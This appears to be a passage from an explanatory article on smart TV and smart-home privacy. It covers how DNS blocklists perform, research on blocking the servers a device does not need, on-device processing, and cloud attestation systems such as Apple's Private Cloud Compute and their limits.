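| Blocklist | Approximate entries | Apps that still showed adverts | Apps that became unusable |
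|---|---|---|---|
| Pi-hole's default lists | 133,000 | 4 | 3 |
| Firebog | 162,000 | 3 | 7 |
| Mother of all Ad-Blocking | 255,000 | 7 | 4 |
| StopAd's smart TV list | 3,000 | 10 | 1 |

Firebog's lists blocked the most adverts but broke seven of the 20 apps, which may account for some of the missing adverts. The longest list blocked fewer adverts and broke more apps than Pi-hole's defaults. No list blocked the adverts in Pluto TV on either platform.

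Missed trackers are harder to notice than broken apps, because tracking doesn't have to produce an advert. None of the lists blocked p.ads.roku.com, a Roku advertising server that more than 100 apps contacted, even though its name contains "ads".

On Fire TV, the lists also covered 71% of the server names that received an advertising ID, which owners can reset, but only 12% of those that received the device's permanent serial number. Varmarken and colleagues found 697 Fire TV apps that sent Amazon both identifiers together, in requests apparently meant to fetch adverts. Ten Roku apps, including Pluto TV and the app from the American public broadcaster PBS, sent both to outside companies. If the lists miss even one server that receives both, its operator can use the serial number to link a new advertising ID to the old one, which undoes the reset.

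These results are nearly seven years old, and both the lists and the apps have changed. But some server names stay in use for years. Samsung's "log-ingestion.samsungacr.com" was already among the 30 names that Samsung sets contacted most in the 2018 home recordings used by Varmarken and colleagues, and it was still in use in 2026, when its traffic disappeared after Côté opted out. A rule written in 2018 to block that server would still have worked eight years later. If a maker sends ACR data to the same server as updates or app traffic, blocking that server can also break other features.

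A device can also bypass a DNS blocker by using a different DNS server specified in its software. *Characterizing Smart Home IoT Traffic in the Wild* (2020) reports that 98% of the smart assistants it covered contacted Google's public DNS servers. A device may do this for reasons unrelated to privacy. Google's Chromecast, for example, used Google's servers to stop people getting round regional restrictions on Netflix and Hulu. *IoT Inspector* (2019) found the same practice in the Netflix app.

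If a television is streaming normally but the blocker's log shows few or no DNS lookups from it, the television is probably using another DNS service. A router can redirect ordinary lookups back to the blocker, but encrypted ones are harder to intercept because they look much like other secure traffic.

### Finding out which servers a device needs

Blocklists are mostly compiled from servers that people have already recognised as trackers. Mandalari, Dubois and colleagues (2021), in *Blocking without Breaking*, instead looked for every server that a device could do without:

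1. They used the device normally at least ten times and listed all the servers it contacted.
2. They blocked one server, restarted the device and tried its main function, such as asking a speaker for the capital of Italy. They repeated this at least ten times.
3. If the function worked in at least 80% of the attempts, they kept the block. If it failed that often, they removed it.
4. They moved on to the next server, leaving the earlier blocks in place.

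Sixteen of the 31 devices contacted at least one server they didn't need. There were 62 such servers in total, including 11 for a Fire TV, eight for a Roku TV and seven of the ten that an Echo Dot contacted. No device needed any server belonging to advertisers or other outside companies. The best existing blocklist contained only six of the 62.

The researchers tried every device once a day for a week with all 62 blocked, and all 217 attempts succeeded. This is good evidence for the group as a whole but much weaker evidence for any one device, because seven successes can't rule out a fault that occurs one time in three. The tests also concentrated on main functions. Mandalari and colleagues found five devices that needed another server for additional functions, including an Echo Dot that needed one to play music.

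The most serious drawback is that a block can make a device less secure while the device still seems to work normally. One server the method classed as unnecessary for a Samsung smart home hub had "fw-update" in its name, so it probably supplied security updates. The hub would still switch the lights on and off without that server, so the owner might not notice the missing updates until someone exploited a flaw. Mandalari and colleagues suggest lifting the blocks occasionally to let updates through, although this also gives the device a chance to send any data it has saved.

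*Intelligent Detection of Non-Essential IoT Traffic on the Home Gateway* (Palmese, Mandalari and colleagues, 2025), a newer test, recorded traffic from eight devices for four months and found far more unnecessary servers. Five of the devices show the range of results.

| Device | Servers it needed | Servers it didn't need | Share of traffic that wasn't needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo Dot, third generation | 2 | 48 | 92.6% |
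| Echo Dot, fourth generation | 2 | 46 | 94.2% |
| Yi Pro home camera | 1 | 36 | 91.6% |
| Roku streaming stick | 1 | 120 | 81.1% |
| TP-Link Kasa light bulb | 1 | 3 | 2.6% |

The two studies used different methods, so these figures don't show that Echo Dots became seven times worse. The older study grouped similar server names and looked at shorter periods, both of which would lower the count. It also found that only a small amount of data went to unnecessary servers while a device was performing its function. Palmese and colleagues included long idle periods, when there is little necessary traffic to compare with the unnecessary traffic.

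They also trained software to recognise unnecessary traffic from its size and timing, without using server names. It almost always classified traffic correctly for devices it had trained on, including traffic to new servers that four of them contacted later. But when the researchers trained it on seven devices and tested it on the eighth, the results varied widely. It recognised one Echo Dot's traffic after training on the other, but did no better than guessing on the Yi camera. Using the software to block traffic from an unfamiliar device might therefore break the device or let it keep sending unnecessary data.

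Blocking the servers a voice assistant can work without would not stop its most sensitive traffic. An Echo sends voice commands to one of the servers it needs, so Amazon would still receive every recording even if the owner blocked all the others.

### Processing on the device

An assistant that answers requests on the device doesn't need to send them anywhere. It may be slower or less capable than one that uses a large model in a data centre, and may need a more expensive device.

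An owner can first disconnect the device from the internet and make a request. If the assistant answers, it didn't need a server for that request. But it may still send a recording or a summary once it reconnects, so the owner also needs to check its network traffic after reconnecting it. Even when data is "processed on the device", the device may send the result elsewhere. The Hisense TV, for example, computed its fingerprints itself and then sent them to an advertising company.

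The maker can also remove local processing later, as Amazon did on the few Echo models that offered it, leaving owners no way to keep it. A software update can make such a change without altering how the assistant sounds or behaves, so the disconnection test is worth repeating after major updates.

### Checking a server before sending it data

Apple and Google have built cloud systems for requests too demanding for a phone. Both are designed so that even the company's staff can't read the data. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024, and Google followed with Private AI Compute in November 2025.

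Systems of this kind rely on attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software a server is running. In outline, it works like this:

1. The chip in the server holds a secret signing key. The chip's maker issues a certificate that lets others recognise signatures made with that key.
2. As the server starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software.
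3. The chip signs the hash together with a public encryption key. Only that server has the matching private key, which it needs to decrypt anything locked with the public one.
4. The phone checks the signature against the maker's certificate, then compares the hash with a list of approved software.
5. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the request with the server's public key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

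Attestation lets a phone check a server before sending it data, so the phone can still withhold the data if the check fails. With an ordinary cloud service, the owner has to trust the company with data it has already received.

The proof doesn't show whether the approved software is trustworthy. A program that copied every request to an advertiser would also have a valid hash. Someone therefore has to examine the software, and owners need to know that the company can't quietly approve a different version for certain servers. Apple records approved software in a public log, from which it can't remove entries unnoticed, and an iPhone will only send requests to servers running software in the log. Apple also publishes the software for researchers to inspect, gives them tools to run it on a Mac, and offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

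| Question | Can attestation answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is the server running the software on the approved list? | Yes, if the chip and its key are sound |
| Does that software delete requests after answering them? | No, someone has to inspect it |
| Has the chip's maker kept its signing keys safe? | No |
| Does the phone perform the check properly? | No, this depends on the phone's own software |
| Does the phone send other data to ordinary servers? | No |

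Apple designs the chip, writes the server software and supplies the phone that checks them. Researchers can catch many kinds of dishonesty or error in such a system, but they can't remove Apple from it entirely. As the last row of the table shows, Private Cloud Compute also doesn't affect the searches that Leith saw the App Store report to Apple, because those go elsewhere.

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review its system in 2025. The system sends messages through a relay meant to hide users' internet addresses, but the reviewers found that the timing of those messages could, in some conditions, help reveal who had sent a request. Google considered the risk low because many people use the relay at once. The reviewers also found flaws in the attestation software that could interrupt the service. They concluded that the design gave strong protection against outsiders and rogue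 employees, but not if Google as a whole decided to get at the data. This is an improvement on a service where one employee might read a conversation, but it is less reassuring to someone who mainly worries about Google itself.

Attackers can also compromise the hardware. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail on Intel and AMD server chips. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted keys that would let an attacker sign false attestations. A phone would accept such an attestation as valid and send its data as usual. The attack requires physical access to the server, which most criminals lack but the company running the data centre has. The researchers didn't attack Apple's chips, which use a different memory design.

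An owner would probably see no sign of any of these failures. iPhone users can export a report of the requests their phone sent to Private Cloud Compute. But the phone compiles this report itself, and the report can't show what a compromised server did with the data.

### Whether these measures only help skilled owners

The objection that few people will use these measures is strongest for network blocking, because someone has to install the blocker, keep its lists current and work out which rule to remove when a channel won't load. Even the prototype that Mandalari and colleagues built for home routers required users to match each device on their network with one the researchers had tested. Côté thinks people shouldn't have to take on a time-consuming networking project to get privacy from a smart TV.

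But a measure that is hard to build isn't necessarily hard to use. Attestation is the most technical of these measures, yet an iPhone performs its checks even if the owner has never heard of it. Anyone can close a shutter or unplug a network cable. Router makers could also build blocking into their routers. The mini PC that Palmese and colleagues used as a router could process a minute of traffic from 50 cameras in less than a minute, so computing power is a smaller obstacle than unfamiliar devices.

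Device makers could remove that obstacle by listing the servers each device needs. In 2019, the internet's main standards body published a format for such lists, Manufacturer Usage Description, which a router can read and enforce automatically. Palmese and colleagues note that makers still typically don't document how their devices normally behave on a network. A maker could also list its tracking server as necessary, so someone would have to test the list by blocking each server in turn, much as Mandalari and colleagues did.

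A maker could counter blocking at the router by programming the television not to open its apps whenever it can't reach the ACR server, much as some websites don't load for visitors who block adverts. Mandalari and colleagues acknowledge that there is no simple defence against this. Vizio already withholds its apps from people who decline to share their data.

The law could require makers to send optional data to separate servers, publish the list of servers a device needs, and keep the device's other features working when an owner blocks any server not on that list. It could also require every television to have a menu option that turns off its internet connection. An inspector could test for all of these requirements on a television bought from a shop, without access to the company's servers.

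Such rules would protect only people in the places that adopt them. *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* notes that the announcements of Texas's settlements with Samsung and LG don't say whether televisions elsewhere will get the same update. Hardware is harder to vary by region than a consent screen, so a law requiring a physical microphone switch might also benefit buyers in other countries if making two versions cost more than putting the switch on every device.
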